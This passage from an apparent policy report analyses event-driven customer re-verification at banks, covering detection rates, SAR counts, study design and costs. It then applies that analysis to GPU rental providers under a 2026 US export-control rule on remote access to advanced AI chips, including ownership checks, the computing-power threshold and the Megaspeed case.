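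The share of alerts that are true also depends on the mix of customers. If the bank applies the same trigger only to a high-risk tier of 10,000 customers, 100 of them real cases, it will get 60 true alerts and 198 false ones. The share of true alerts rises to 23%, although the trigger is no better. Two banks with identical software can therefore report very different false-positive rates, and a bank can lower its own rate by applying the software to riskier customers.

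As a rough comparison, if the same imaginary bank reviewed every customer once every five years, it would open 200,000 files a year, and about 200 of them would belong to real cases. The triggers bring analysts 600 real cases a year with about a tenth of the files. That would be a very strong argument for event-driven review if the 60% were true. If triggers caught only 20%, the two methods would reach the same number of real cases, and below that periodic review would reach more, though triggers would still need far fewer files.

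So the argument depends heavily on the catch rate, and none of the consultants' or vendors' claims includes one. A bank can easily count its false alerts, but to learn how many criminals produced no alert, it has to check customers it has no reason to suspect.

### Why SAR counts are a poor measure

Counting SARs does not avoid this difficulty, because the number a bank files depends on many things besides the amount of crime it finds. If event-driven review led to more SARs, that alone would not show that it had found more crime.

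Changes in the law can affect how many reports firms file. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that US filings rose 55% above their earlier trend after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. In the Netherlands, reports of unusual transactions from all types of firm rose from 722,239 in 2020 to 1,230,411 in 2021. Crypto firms accounted for more than half of the increase, with their reports rising from 7,309 to 301,928. Over the same period, the number of transactions the Dutch financial intelligence unit classed as suspicious fell by 7%.

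Commercial pressure can also make a high count of suspicious activity reports (SARs) a bad sign. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) argues that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and lead to more suspicious activity. US counties with more competition between banks and lower profitability had more SARs. A bank's SARs might rise because it is getting better at spotting criminals or because more of its customers are criminals.

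Dutch banks provide the best case for taking the counts seriously. Under pressure from supervisors and prosecutors, they hired thousands of staff, and their reports rose from 22,789 in 2017 to 262,991 in 2021. If the new reports had been mostly padding, one would expect a smaller proportion of them to be any good. In fact the number classed as suspicious rose almost as fast, from 4,163 to 47,325. That is about 18% of reports in both years, although the proportion swung between 9% and 23% in the years between. (The match is only approximate, since the authorities may classify a report in a later year than the bank makes it.)

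Dutch courts convicted about 600 people of money laundering in 2016 and about 1,100 in 2020, far less than an elevenfold increase. The banks told DNB that their reports hardly ever lead to criminal proceedings. They may be too pessimistic, because they also complained that they get little feedback. A bank can't judge its detection by the number of reports it files if it can't find out what happened to them.

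The quality of SARs also varies. According to the FFIEC, US examiners treat a SAR's content as critical because investigators need to be able to use it. An article on SAR quality by the law firm Adams & Reese says that filings often left out information investigators needed, and that some described activity too minor to report. An IRS criminal investigator interviewed for the article stressed quality over quantity. Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide "Operational Value" to Law Enforcement Investigations* describes an older study by RUSI, a British security think tank, that reached the conclusion in Hardy's title.

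Early detection can also reduce the number of SARs, which makes SAR counts a particularly misleading measure of event-driven review. If Alder Bay's bank had questioned Denner in month 9 and he had taken his business elsewhere, it might have filed one report or none. If it had noticed him only in month 36, it could have reported more than a year of suspicious payments, and its SAR figures would have looked better even though its control was much worse.

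### A study that would settle the question

A large bank about to introduce event-driven review could test it by controlling the order in which customers move to the new system. KYC360's *Event-Driven KYC Monitoring vs Periodic Reviews*, a vendor's guide, suggests running scheduled and event-driven controls side by side during a pilot, but a proper study needs a few additions.

The first is a random order. The bank could divide its customers into twelve groups with the same mix of risk tiers and draw lots to decide which group moves each month. For most of a year, it would review some customers on the calendar alone and others in response to triggers as well. Statisticians call this staggered adoption. A new law or a wave of fraud should affect both kinds of customer equally, because the bank would have both at the same time. KYC360 recommends starting with lower-risk customers, and Capgemini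 says that some firms do this while others start with high-risk ones. Either choice may make sense for managing the project, but it would make the comparison unreliable because the early groups would differ from the late ones from the outset.

Related companies should go into the same group. Otherwise an alert about one company could lead an analyst to its sister company in the group without triggers. Every group should keep its existing review dates during the study, so that no customer gets less scrutiny than before. The study will then measure what triggers add to scheduled reviews. The bank would need a second experiment to find out whether it can lengthen its review intervals.

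The main outcome should be time to detection, counted from the day of the change to the day someone at the bank recognised it. For a sale of shares, the start date would come from the share register, and for a change in payments, from the first payment that didn't fit. The bank must also count the changes it never detected. Suppose one system finds 10 of 100 hidden sales, after 30 days on average, and another finds 60, after 200 days on average. Averaging only the detected cases would make the first system look better, even though it missed 90 sales. It would be better to report the share of changes found within 30 days, within a year and by the end of the study.

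To find those missed changes, the bank has to review a random sample of unflagged customers. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a customer is in or whether it has triggered an alert. The bank should mix in some flagged files, with the alert history removed, so that reviewers can't assume every file is clean. Reviewers also need sources that the triggers don't use. If they check the same company registry as the software, they will miss the same hidden owners, so they should ask the customer for its share register or buy data from another supplier.

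*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a partial precedent for this. A bank tested a model that automatically closed low-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team checked the closed ones. The team could find the model's mistakes, but it never saw customers who had raised no alert.

The sample would have to be large. In the million-customer example, 979,420 customers go unflagged and 400 of them are real cases, or about one in 2,450. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about four. The bank would do better to sample more heavily from its high-risk tier, where 40 real cases remain among 9,742 unflagged customers. A sample of 5,000 there would contain about 20, and the bank could weight the results to represent all its customers.

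The study could measure changes of owner with far fewer files than it would need for crimes, because changes of owner are more common. If 5% of corporate customers change owners each year, a random sample of 1,000 corporate files would include about 50 changes a year. The bank might therefore learn within a year or two whether its files are more up to date, but still be unsure whether it detects more crime. Measuring crime detection would require more customers, a longer wait and some feedback from the police, because a reviewer's suspicion is only a substitute for a proven case.

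A supervisor would be better placed than any single bank to run the study, because it could combine several banks' customers and publish overall rates without revealing a SAR. DNB has built a transaction monitoring model to challenge the ones banks use, and a similar model could select extra unflagged customers for review. But a single bank could start with the blind sample alone, which would show roughly how much its triggers miss.

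## What event-driven review costs and saves

A bank can measure what its reviews cost far more easily than how much crime they find, because it knows how many analysts it employs and what it pays them. But most public cost figures cover something other than event-driven review.

### The US estimate of 2016

FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) officially estimates that the US rule would cost about 29,000 institutions and their customers $370–520 million in the first year. The ten-year cost would be $1.15–2.15 billion, with later costs discounted by 7% a year.

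Staff training makes up about half or more of the first-year cost. Most of the rest is the time spent identifying owners when companies open accounts. FinCEN assumed 8 million new accounts a year, 20 to 40 extra minutes each, and a clerk earning $16.77 an hour. That time therefore costs $45–89 million in the first year, or about $6 to $11 per account.

The agency couldn't value the benefits because it had no reliable way to predict how much crime the rule would prevent. Instead, it did a break-even analysis, which calculates how much crime the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. It took its highest estimate of the costs it had counted, about $2.15 billion, and added $10 billion for computer upgrades, a figure it considered improbably high. To cover that total, the rule would have to reduce the proceeds of US financial crime by 0.6% a year, or $1.46 billion in 2016. With a lower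 figure for computer costs, 0.16% would be enough.

The analysis contains no evidence that the rule would reach these thresholds, although they look easy to reach. FinCEN had no data to show whether the reduction would be 0.6% or 0.06%.

The costs were also uncertain. FinCEN's preliminary assessment (2015) had put the first-year cost at only $95–220 million. The estimate rose within five months, mainly because the agency added the cost of designing the training and rewriting procedures. For computer upgrades it had a handful of estimates from interviews: about $20 million at one large bank, $3–5 million at a mid-sized one and $50,000–70,000 at a small credit union. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Questions FinCEN Analysis of Due Diligence Rule* (2016) reports that the American Bankers Association, a trade group, objected that the preliminary assessment understated costs and overstated benefits.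 The association complained that the agency had relied on telephone calls to an unspecified number of institutions and had ignored the cost of testing and adjusting new software. It had an interest in a high estimate, but both complaints seem fair.

None of these totals includes event-driven review, because FinCEN treated ongoing due diligence as an existing duty with no measurable extra cost. When a small bank said it would need tracking software costing thousands of dollars, the agency replied that the rule didn't require any. FinCEN also rejected the option of identifying the owners of all existing accounts without estimating its cost, although it expected "substantial" costs and possibly much larger benefits than those of the final rule.

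GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2016), a report to Congress by its audit office, repeats the estimate as $153–287 million a year. It also puts annual record-keeping at about 7 million hours, or roughly 243 per institution. GAO was checking whether the agency had followed the required procedure, so its report doesn't independently confirm the numbers.

The 2016 figures give a rough ceiling on what the February 2026 order can save. Identifying owners at every new account was expected to take bank and customer time worth $106–210 million in the first year, in 2014 dollars. The order removes only the repeat checks, which had already become lighter, so it should save considerably less. NICE Actimize also sees "no clear evidence" that regulatory change alone will reduce the cost of compliance.

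### What Dutch banks spend

The Netherlands has better figures because its central bank, DNB, surveyed the four largest banks about their actual spending for its 2022 report. In 2021 those banks spent more than €1.1 billion, or 8% of their administrative costs, on preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, and had more than 10,000 full-time staff doing it. The whole banking sector spent nearly €1.4 billion and employed nearly 13,000 staff on this work.

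Most of the money went on wages. About a quarter of the four banks' spending paid for repairing past failures, and 28 Dutch banks had repair programmes under way.

These banks already used some event-driven review. They reviewed riskier customers on a schedule, but often reviewed those in the lowest-risk tier only after a specific signal, such as unusually large cash deposits. DNB thought the banks still asked safe customers too many questions for fear of breaking the law. It suggested a bank might skip some questions in a review if the customer's payments showed no increased risk.

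The Dutch banking association later produced a guideline on risk-based checks and promised that honest customers would get "fewer difficult questions", NL Times reported. The newspaper says the checks occupy tens of thousands of employees and cost billions of euros. Both figures are well above the 2021 count, so either spending had grown a great deal or the newspaper rounded up a lot.

The results have been mixed. NL Times also reports that a central bank inspection begun in July 2022 found large differences between banks. Some were delaying or scaling back improvements to their controls, and several didn't always report customers who might be laundering money. Customers were still complaining in late 2025. AML Intelligence's *Compliance at Dutch banks can be a burden for customers, watchdog finds* (2025) covers a new central bank study that linked the problems to "tensions within a risk-based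 approach".

None of this shows that risk-based review saved money. A later fall in spending might not show it either, because the four banks' costs could drop by about €275 million a year when the repair programmes end, even if they review customers the same way.

Another finding raises doubts about reviewing low-risk customers only after a signal. Many of the customers whom the four banks dropped in 2021 because of laundering risk had been in the low or moderate tier. DNB reads this as a possible sign of poor risk rating. But those tiers presumably hold most of the banks' customers, so many of the exits would probably come from them even if the ratings were good. The exits could also mean that the signals were working. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of customers in each tier and the reason for each exit.

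### Figures from consultants and vendors

Fenergo, which sells KYC software, says that the average review costs $2,200 and that over half of financial institutions take between 61 and 150 days to complete one. Both figures appear in A-Team Insight's *Fenergo Perpetual KYC Service Offers Operational Efficiencies, Reduced Costs and Risk*, a trade-press report on the launch of a Fenergo product. The report doesn't give the sample size or the kinds of customer the average covers.

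At the wage in the US estimate, $2,200 would pay a clerk for 131 hours. Analysts earn more than clerks, and the figure may include overheads, but it still seems very high for a routine check on a small company. It also seems high when applied to Dutch data. DNB's published exit rates imply that the four banks had about 2.1 million business customers. Reviewing each one every five years at $2,200 would cost about $930 million a year, a large part of what those banks spent on anti-laundering work overall. The $2,200 figure is more believable as an average for large corporate clients with complicated ownership.

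The consultancy BCG's figure of "up to 50%" covers more than event-driven review. In *The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution*, Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues (2025) apply it to programmes that overhaul a bank's financial crime operations, and add that the saving depends on the starting point. They don't say how many banks achieved it. Their examples include a large EU bank where software compiles and summarises client files, which more than halves the time analysts spend gathering data. That software would work with any review schedule.

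The software company Unique says that the 2024 Financial Crime Report by the accounting firm PwC found that banks adopting perpetual KYC cut maintenance costs by as much as 40%. Two searches for the PwC report found no original containing the figure. Unique took the claim from *Perpetual KYC (pKYC)*, a blog post by the identity-verification vendor iDenfy. The post says only that organisations "can reduce" costs by up to that much, but Unique reported the saving as one that banks had achieved.

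PwC's page on perpetual KYC gives a higher estimate, with a potential saving for a medium-sized bank of 60–80%, or about $14.4 million a year on its corporate customers. Romeo's article for GARP, the risk managers' association, repeats the range and gives a figure of $13.2 million for retail customers. A-Team Insight's *Getting Real About Perpetual KYC* urges banks and vendors to be realistic but quotes only the top of the range, "up to 80%". PwC expects the saving to come from automating the steps of a periodic review, with people handling only the complex cases. Its estimate is of what automation could save, so it can't show what banks have saved by reviewing customers in response to events.

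### A budget for 100,000 corporate clients

A worked example shows what the saving depends on. Suppose a bank has 100,000 corporate clients. It reviews 10% of them every year, 30% every three years and 60% every five years:

10,000 + 10,000 + 12,000 = 32,000 reviews a year

At $2,200 each, these cost $70.4 million. The price is doubtful, but using the same one throughout makes the designs comparable.

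The bank now keeps the 10,000 yearly reviews of its riskiest clients and replaces the rest with triggers, which produce 15,000 alerts a year. Software closes 70% of the alerts and analysts review the other 4,500, so the bank does 14,500 reviews for $31.9 million. The result can be very different if the triggers are noisier or the software is less capable.

| Design | Reviews a year | Cost | Compared with the calendar |
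|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every one, three and five years | 32,000 | $70.4m | |
| Yearly reviews plus 15,000 alerts, software closes 70% | 14,500 | $31.9m | $38.5m less |
| Yearly reviews plus 40,000 alerts, software closes 30% | 38,000 | $83.6m | $13.2m more |
| The 15,000-alert design, plus manual five-yearly reviews of the other 90,000 clients | 32,500 | $71.5m | $1.1m more |

The bank saves money only if analysts have to review fewer than 22,000 alerts a year. If software closes 70% of alerts, the limit on total alerts is about 73,000 a year. If it closes 30%, the limit is about 31,000, or roughly one alert per client every three years. A registry feed that reports every change of director or address could easily produce more alerts than that.

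Capgemini says early adopters have cut their periodic review workloads by as much as 90%. In the example, periodic reviews fall by 69% in both designs that rely on triggers alone for the other 90,000 clients, including the one that costs $13.2 million more. A bank that reports only the fall in periodic reviews leaves out the work that replaced them.

The saving comes from abandoning the 22,000 less frequent reviews, not from the triggers. Without those reviews, the bank would save $48.4 million. It would then spend $9.9 million of that on reviewing alerts, in the hope of catching what the old reviews would have caught.

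EU law will require a maximum review interval, and manually reviewing the other 90,000 clients every five years would add 18,000 reviews a year and remove the whole saving. The bank could recover a little of it by restarting a client's five-year interval after each alert review. If the 4,500 alert reviews fall at random among those clients, the bank would need about 15,800 scheduled reviews instead of 18,000, and the total cost would be about $66.8 million. Automating the scheduled reviews would save much more. If software could complete 80% of the 18,000 from registers and other reliable sources, only 3,600 would need an analyst, and the total would fall to $39.8 million.

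Using one price for every review also exaggerates the saving, because the bank keeps its most expensive reviews and drops the cheaper ones. Suppose a high-risk review costs $4,000. To keep the average at $2,200, the others must cost about $1,380. If alert reviews also cost $1,380, the saving in the 15,000-alert design falls from $38.5 million to about $24 million.

The bank also pays for the platform and data. Quantifind's *Advancing Risk Monitoring with Perpetual KYC (pKYC)* (2025), a vendor's summary of a panel discussion, warns that per-request data fees become unsustainable at this scale, although the panel considered people the larger cost. If the bank checks each client against five sources every day at 10 cents a check (an invented price), it will pay about $18 million a year, or three-quarters of the remaining saving. Weekly checks would cost $2.6 million and catch changes of owner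 soon enough.

The bank must also build or buy the system. The $20 million estimate that a large bank gave FinCEN covered only the changes needed for the new ownership rule, so a full platform could well cost more. If the bank runs the old schedule alongside the triggers for a year to test them, it will do 36,500 reviews and spend $80.3 million, before paying for the platform. A saving in the first year is unlikely, but a bank with good data could plausibly save money in the third or fourth.

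### What customers pay

Customers also spend time on these checks, and that time doesn't appear in a bank's budget. In the US estimate, FinCEN valued the extra time customers spend opening accounts at $477–955 million over ten years, more than 40% of all the costs it counted.

Some Dutch bank customers object to repeated and intrusive questions. DNB, the Dutch central bank, telephoned 31 people who had contacted its information desk in the first half of 2022. Some said their bank had asked for tax returns, balances at other banks or information from the distant past without a clear reason. Customers also disliked sending the same information twice, and some felt they had to prove their innocence. Almost all supported the fight against money laundering. People who contact the information desk are more likely than most to have had a bad experience, so the interviews don't show how common these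 complaints are.

Event-driven review could reduce this burden or add to it. In the budget example, the calendar schedule requires 22,000 reviews a year of clients outside the high-risk tier. The 15,000-alert design reduces that to 4,500, while the 40,000-alert design raises it to 28,000. Those clients may also find the questions harder to answer, because an analyst following up an alert will want an explanation, not just a current address. Banks told DNB they would like to use public registers more so that they could ask customers less.

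Some customers lose services. The survey of the four largest Dutch banks gives these figures for 2021:

| Action | All reasons | Because of laundering or terrorist financing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship ended | Nearly 45,000 | 7,700 |
| Services limited | About 52,000 | About 45,000 |
| Applicant rejected | About 34,000 | About 7,000, a rough estimate |

The 7,700 closures were about twice the number in 2016. Limits on services were almost six times as common as closures, but they can be mild, such as a restriction on using cash. DNB doesn't say how many were full blocks or how long they lasted, so the 45,000 figure can't be used as a count of frozen accounts.

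The survey doesn't count wrongful closures either. DNB's interview *Biggest money laundering risks must be given top priority* accepts that banks will sometimes end a relationship unjustifiably because they can rely only on information they gather themselves. Banks told DNB that customers who challenge a closure in court win "relatively often", partly because judges recognise how hard it is to open an account elsewhere. Those wins don't give an error rate for all 7,700, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to sue. The total also includes customers who refused to answer questions, who may have had something to hide or may just have found the questions offensive.

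The central bank found no sign that banks were excluding whole sectors, but the risk of closure varied by sector. Transport firms were about three times as likely as construction firms to lose their accounts (0.42% against 0.13%), although banks closed more construction accounts in total (231 against 153).

A bank that moves to event-driven review could measure much of this harm from its own records. For each restriction or closure, it could store the trigger, the duration and whether staff reversed the decision. If staff lift half of a trigger's restrictions within a month, that trigger is probably hurting many innocent customers, and the bank should require an analyst to speak to the customer before it limits the account.

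## What GPU rental providers must find out and what they can observe

The laws that make banks keep customer files current don't cover GPU rental providers. But since 19 November 2026, US export controls have given providers with data centers outside the United States a strong reason to find out who owns their customers and to notice when the owner changes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently still rent time on them in nearby countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in the National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. BIS (2026) said its new rule should keep companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries.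 It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027.

### The threshold

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or will do so. TPP stands for total processing performance, a rating based on a chip's claimed peak speed. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. BIS gives no hardware equivalents, so National Law Review worked out its own:

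| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount by the industry's standards. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 758 of them need a little over one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS declined to enforce and has now rescinded, would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

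TPP measures capacity, so a provider can't calculate it from a bill for chip-hours. A customer that rents 100 H100s for a year uses 876,000 chip-hours but has access to only about 1.6 million TPP. A customer that rents 758 H100s for one day uses about 18,000 chip-hours but exceeds the threshold.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The location of the customer's own office doesn't matter, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that its older restrictions on chip sales work the same way, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

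According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also extends to customers that train or provide models for covered companies. A Malaysian start-up with Malaysian owners could bring its provider under the rule by training a model for a client in Beijing.

Providers can't stay below the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers. Data centers count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. If covered companies rent 500 H100s at one site and 400 at a linked site, neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined capacity of about 14.2 million TPP does.

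### Each customer separately or all of them together?

Lawyers' descriptions of the threshold differ on whether it applies to each covered customer separately or to all of them combined. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Katten refer to access provided to "a company", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests a combined limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity among the main points the industry should consider commenting on.

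Whether BIS pools customers or counts them separately could decide whether a provider needs a licence. Suppose seven covered companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, for a total of about 11.1 million TPP. An eighth customer, not covered, also rents 100. If a Chinese group buys the eighth customer, that customer becomes covered and the total rises to about 12.7 million, although nobody has rented another chip. The provider would then need a licence if BIS pools customers, but not if it counts them separately, because each customer rents only about 1.6 million TPP.

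The pooled reading seems more likely. The wording that the commentators quote limits what the data center provides and gives no customer its own allowance. BIS had included a per-customer limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, so it could have written one here. Pooling also stops a customer from avoiding the limit by dividing one large rental among several affiliates. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious provider would keep a running total for all covered customers and update it when any of them changes owner.

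### What sellers have to ask

A seller that wants to show it didn't know about a prohibited use has to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks should establish whether people or companies in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS wants to keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

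This check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, a Japanese company with one Chinese shareholder holding 30% probably isn't covered by the licence requirement, because that shareholder isn't its ultimate parent, but the provider would still need to find the stake to conclude this. The US bank rule has a 25% threshold, but BIS's phrase, "direct or indirect ownership or control", contains no percentage. Providers can't sensibly apply it to every small shareholder of a listed company, so unless BIS sets a minimum, they will have to choose one themselves.

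If a data center refuses to provide enough information, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is much stricter than the US bank rule, under which a bank that hears of no change may have nothing to update. The presumption applies to the seller, but the provider may not get its chips as a result. A provider that never asked its customers who owned them is in almost the same position as one that refuses to answer.

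The information could still be poor, because the seller depends mostly on what the provider says and the provider depends mostly on what its customers say. A customer's false statement can therefore pass through both checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give providers the right to ask about a customer's own customers.

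The US government had previously applied similar KYC requirements case by case or through agreements with individual countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China requires the buyer to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### After the chips are installed

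A provider can need a licence long after buying its chips, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack. The duty falls on whoever possesses the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centers run by US companies.

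According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), when a chip sale needs no licence, the seller must tell the recipient that using the chips to give covered companies more than 12,000,000 TPP will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. The seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance.

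Alder Bay, a hypothetical AI start-up, rents 800 H100s from a provider in Malaysia. In month 0 Ruiz and Cole own it, so it isn't a covered company. In month 8 Ruiz sells her 60% to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. Alder Bay now has a Chinese parent and access to about 12.7 million TPP. Its provider needs a licence to continue, however BIS counts customers, but may not know about the sale.

It is less clear whether the provider has to repeat its ownership checks to find this out. The rule depends on what a party knew at the time of a transaction, and the lawyers' accounts describe no review dates like those in EU banking law. But not knowing is only a partial defence, because "knowledge" under the export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a party deliberately avoided the facts. A provider that never asks again could therefore be taking a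 considerable risk, especially if the sale was in the news.

Buying more chips will also lead to new checks, because each seller will want current information. The timing will be as haphazard as it was for US banks when they had to check a company's owners every time it opened an account. A provider that expands every few months will have to check its customers often, while one that buys a single cluster and rents it out for four years may never have to answer another seller's questions.

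Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that don't obtain one may "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't define "significant" here, although it seems to mean the same threshold. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

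A provider can't tell whether it needs this licence until it knows where its existing customers' ultimate parents are. Any provider with enough chips to exceed the threshold therefore in effect has to review its whole customer base once before the transition ends.

### The dispute over authority

BIS had advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the new rule narrows that position considerably but doesn't entirely reverse it.

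BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict access through the cloud, but Congress hasn't passed it. If BIS needed the bill, it is hard to see how it could do the same thing by regulation, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the agency has statutory authority for every part of the rule. The government seems to have been divided, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it.

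BIS's case is strongest for new sales, because a seller ships a physical chip across a border and the agency already controls shipments according to what the buyer will do with them. It is weakest when a chip has been in Malaysia for two years and stays there while the company renting it changes owner. BIS has to call that a transfer, even though the provider supplies the customer only with computing time.

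The agency also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It now reads its 2023 restrictions as covering chips exported to a data center where a covered company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50% of total computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

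The 50% test could matter a great deal to small providers. Suppose a provider has 200 H100s, or about 3.2 million TPP, and rents 120 of them to a Chinese company. The provider is far below the new threshold, but the customer uses 60% of the data center. On BIS's reading, the sale of those chips may have needed a licence if the rental was already planned when they were exported.

### Data centers inside the United States

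As written, the new rule does not cover computing power rented from a data center in the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. A covered company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, although sanctions and other controls might still apply. The rule therefore does not require a provider whose chips are all in Texas to ask who owns its customers.

A January 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have filled some of this gap by requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be misused. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order, which told the department to require records of the internet addresses customers logged in from, with dates and times, as part of the "ongoing verification" of who owned each account. This is closer to event-driven review than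 to a fixed schedule, but while a login address can suggest that someone new is using an account, it doesn't show who owns the company.

The department hadn't finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked a different executive order, from October 2023, that the reporting of large AI models depended on.

The idea of borrowing KYC from banks for this purpose is slightly older. In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to carry out KYC, keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that renting gives more control than selling, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. They wanted a threshold that would single out companies developing the most advanced models and would rise or fall as AI changed.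 The 2026 rule instead uses a fixed number and applies it according to where the customer or its parent has its headquarters.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

GPU rental providers keep records of what they rent out and whom they bill. They can learn a fair amount from these records without opening a customer's files.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
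| Number of chips rented at once | The customer's TPP, almost exactly | Who benefits from the computing |
| Chip-hours | Sudden growth, or a move from occasional to constant use | Whether the reason is harmless |
| Billing | A new payer, bank or billing country | A new owner who leaves the payment arrangements alone |
| Login locations | Access from a new country | The person behind a virtual private network, or the customer's parent |
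| Network layout | Which chips work as one cluster, and which of the provider's sites share work | Capacity the customer rents elsewhere |

Without reading customer data, a provider can't see the code, the training data, the model or the questions people ask it, but it may be able to guess the type of work. Weeks of steady power use, with heavy traffic between hundreds of chips, suggest that the customer is training a large model, though the pattern looks much the same whether the customer is in Osaka or Beijing. A provider that rents out whole machines may not know how busy the chips are unless it measures power or network traffic.

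The records are therefore very good for applying the 12,000,000 threshold but poor for deciding which customers count towards it. At Alder Bay, the number of chips, the bills and the login locations could stay the same after the sale in month 8. Login locations are especially easy to misread. An engineer from a Canadian company might log in while visiting Shanghai, and a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary might log in only from Singapore. The rule covers the subsidiary but not the Canadian company. The provider would have to learn about owners from the customer or outside sources, much as a bank does.

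One exception in the rule is also hard to check from outside. A data center that provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" needs no licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, and one that generates new content doesn't qualify. Chip counts and bills can't reliably show which kind of system a customer runs, so the provider would need the customer's statement, a contract that lets it inspect the system, or both.

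A covered company could also rent 400 H100s from each of two unconnected providers. Neither would see more than 6.3 million TPP, and BIS probably would not treat their data centers as linked.

### The Megaspeed exits

Two landlords in Southeast Asia have dropped the GPU rental company Megaspeed, both after the US government acted. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, gave Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips and is alleged to have also diverted chips to China. Bridge Data Centres removed it from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after a US investigation began. DayOne Data Centers kept a Megaspeed unit called Speedmatrix until November, when the United States put Megaspeed and its units on a trade blacklist, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. DayOne started telling its lenders on 24 November, immediately after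 the blacklisting, and said it would end the relationship within 90 days. The newspaper's sources for DayOne's plans are anonymous.

Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 H100s at the same rough figure of 1.5 kilowatts each. A landlord can easily measure that power but is one step further from the people using the chips than a GPU rental provider is. A blacklisting is one of the clearest possible trigger events, but it came about nine months after Bridge had acted on news of the investigation.

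Lenders and investors have also added pressure. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, US banks that had lent money to its Malaysian site tightened the wording of their loan documents to limit their legal risk. DayOne has put its planned US share sale on hold, and people familiar with the matter said it would need to remove every link to Megaspeed before investors would consider it again.

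## Re-verifying GPU rental customers: what carries over from banking

The landlords that dropped Megaspeed did so only after the US government acted. A GPU rental provider that wants to notice such problems itself could use most of a bank's procedure for re-checking customers. It would need to redesign several steps, mainly because rentals can be short and a provider can't take back computing that a customer has already used.

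The procedure below is a proposal. Nobody appears to have tried all of it on GPU rental customers, and even in banking most of the evidence comes from enforcement cases and arithmetic.

| Bank step | Does it carry over? | Main reason | Banking evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
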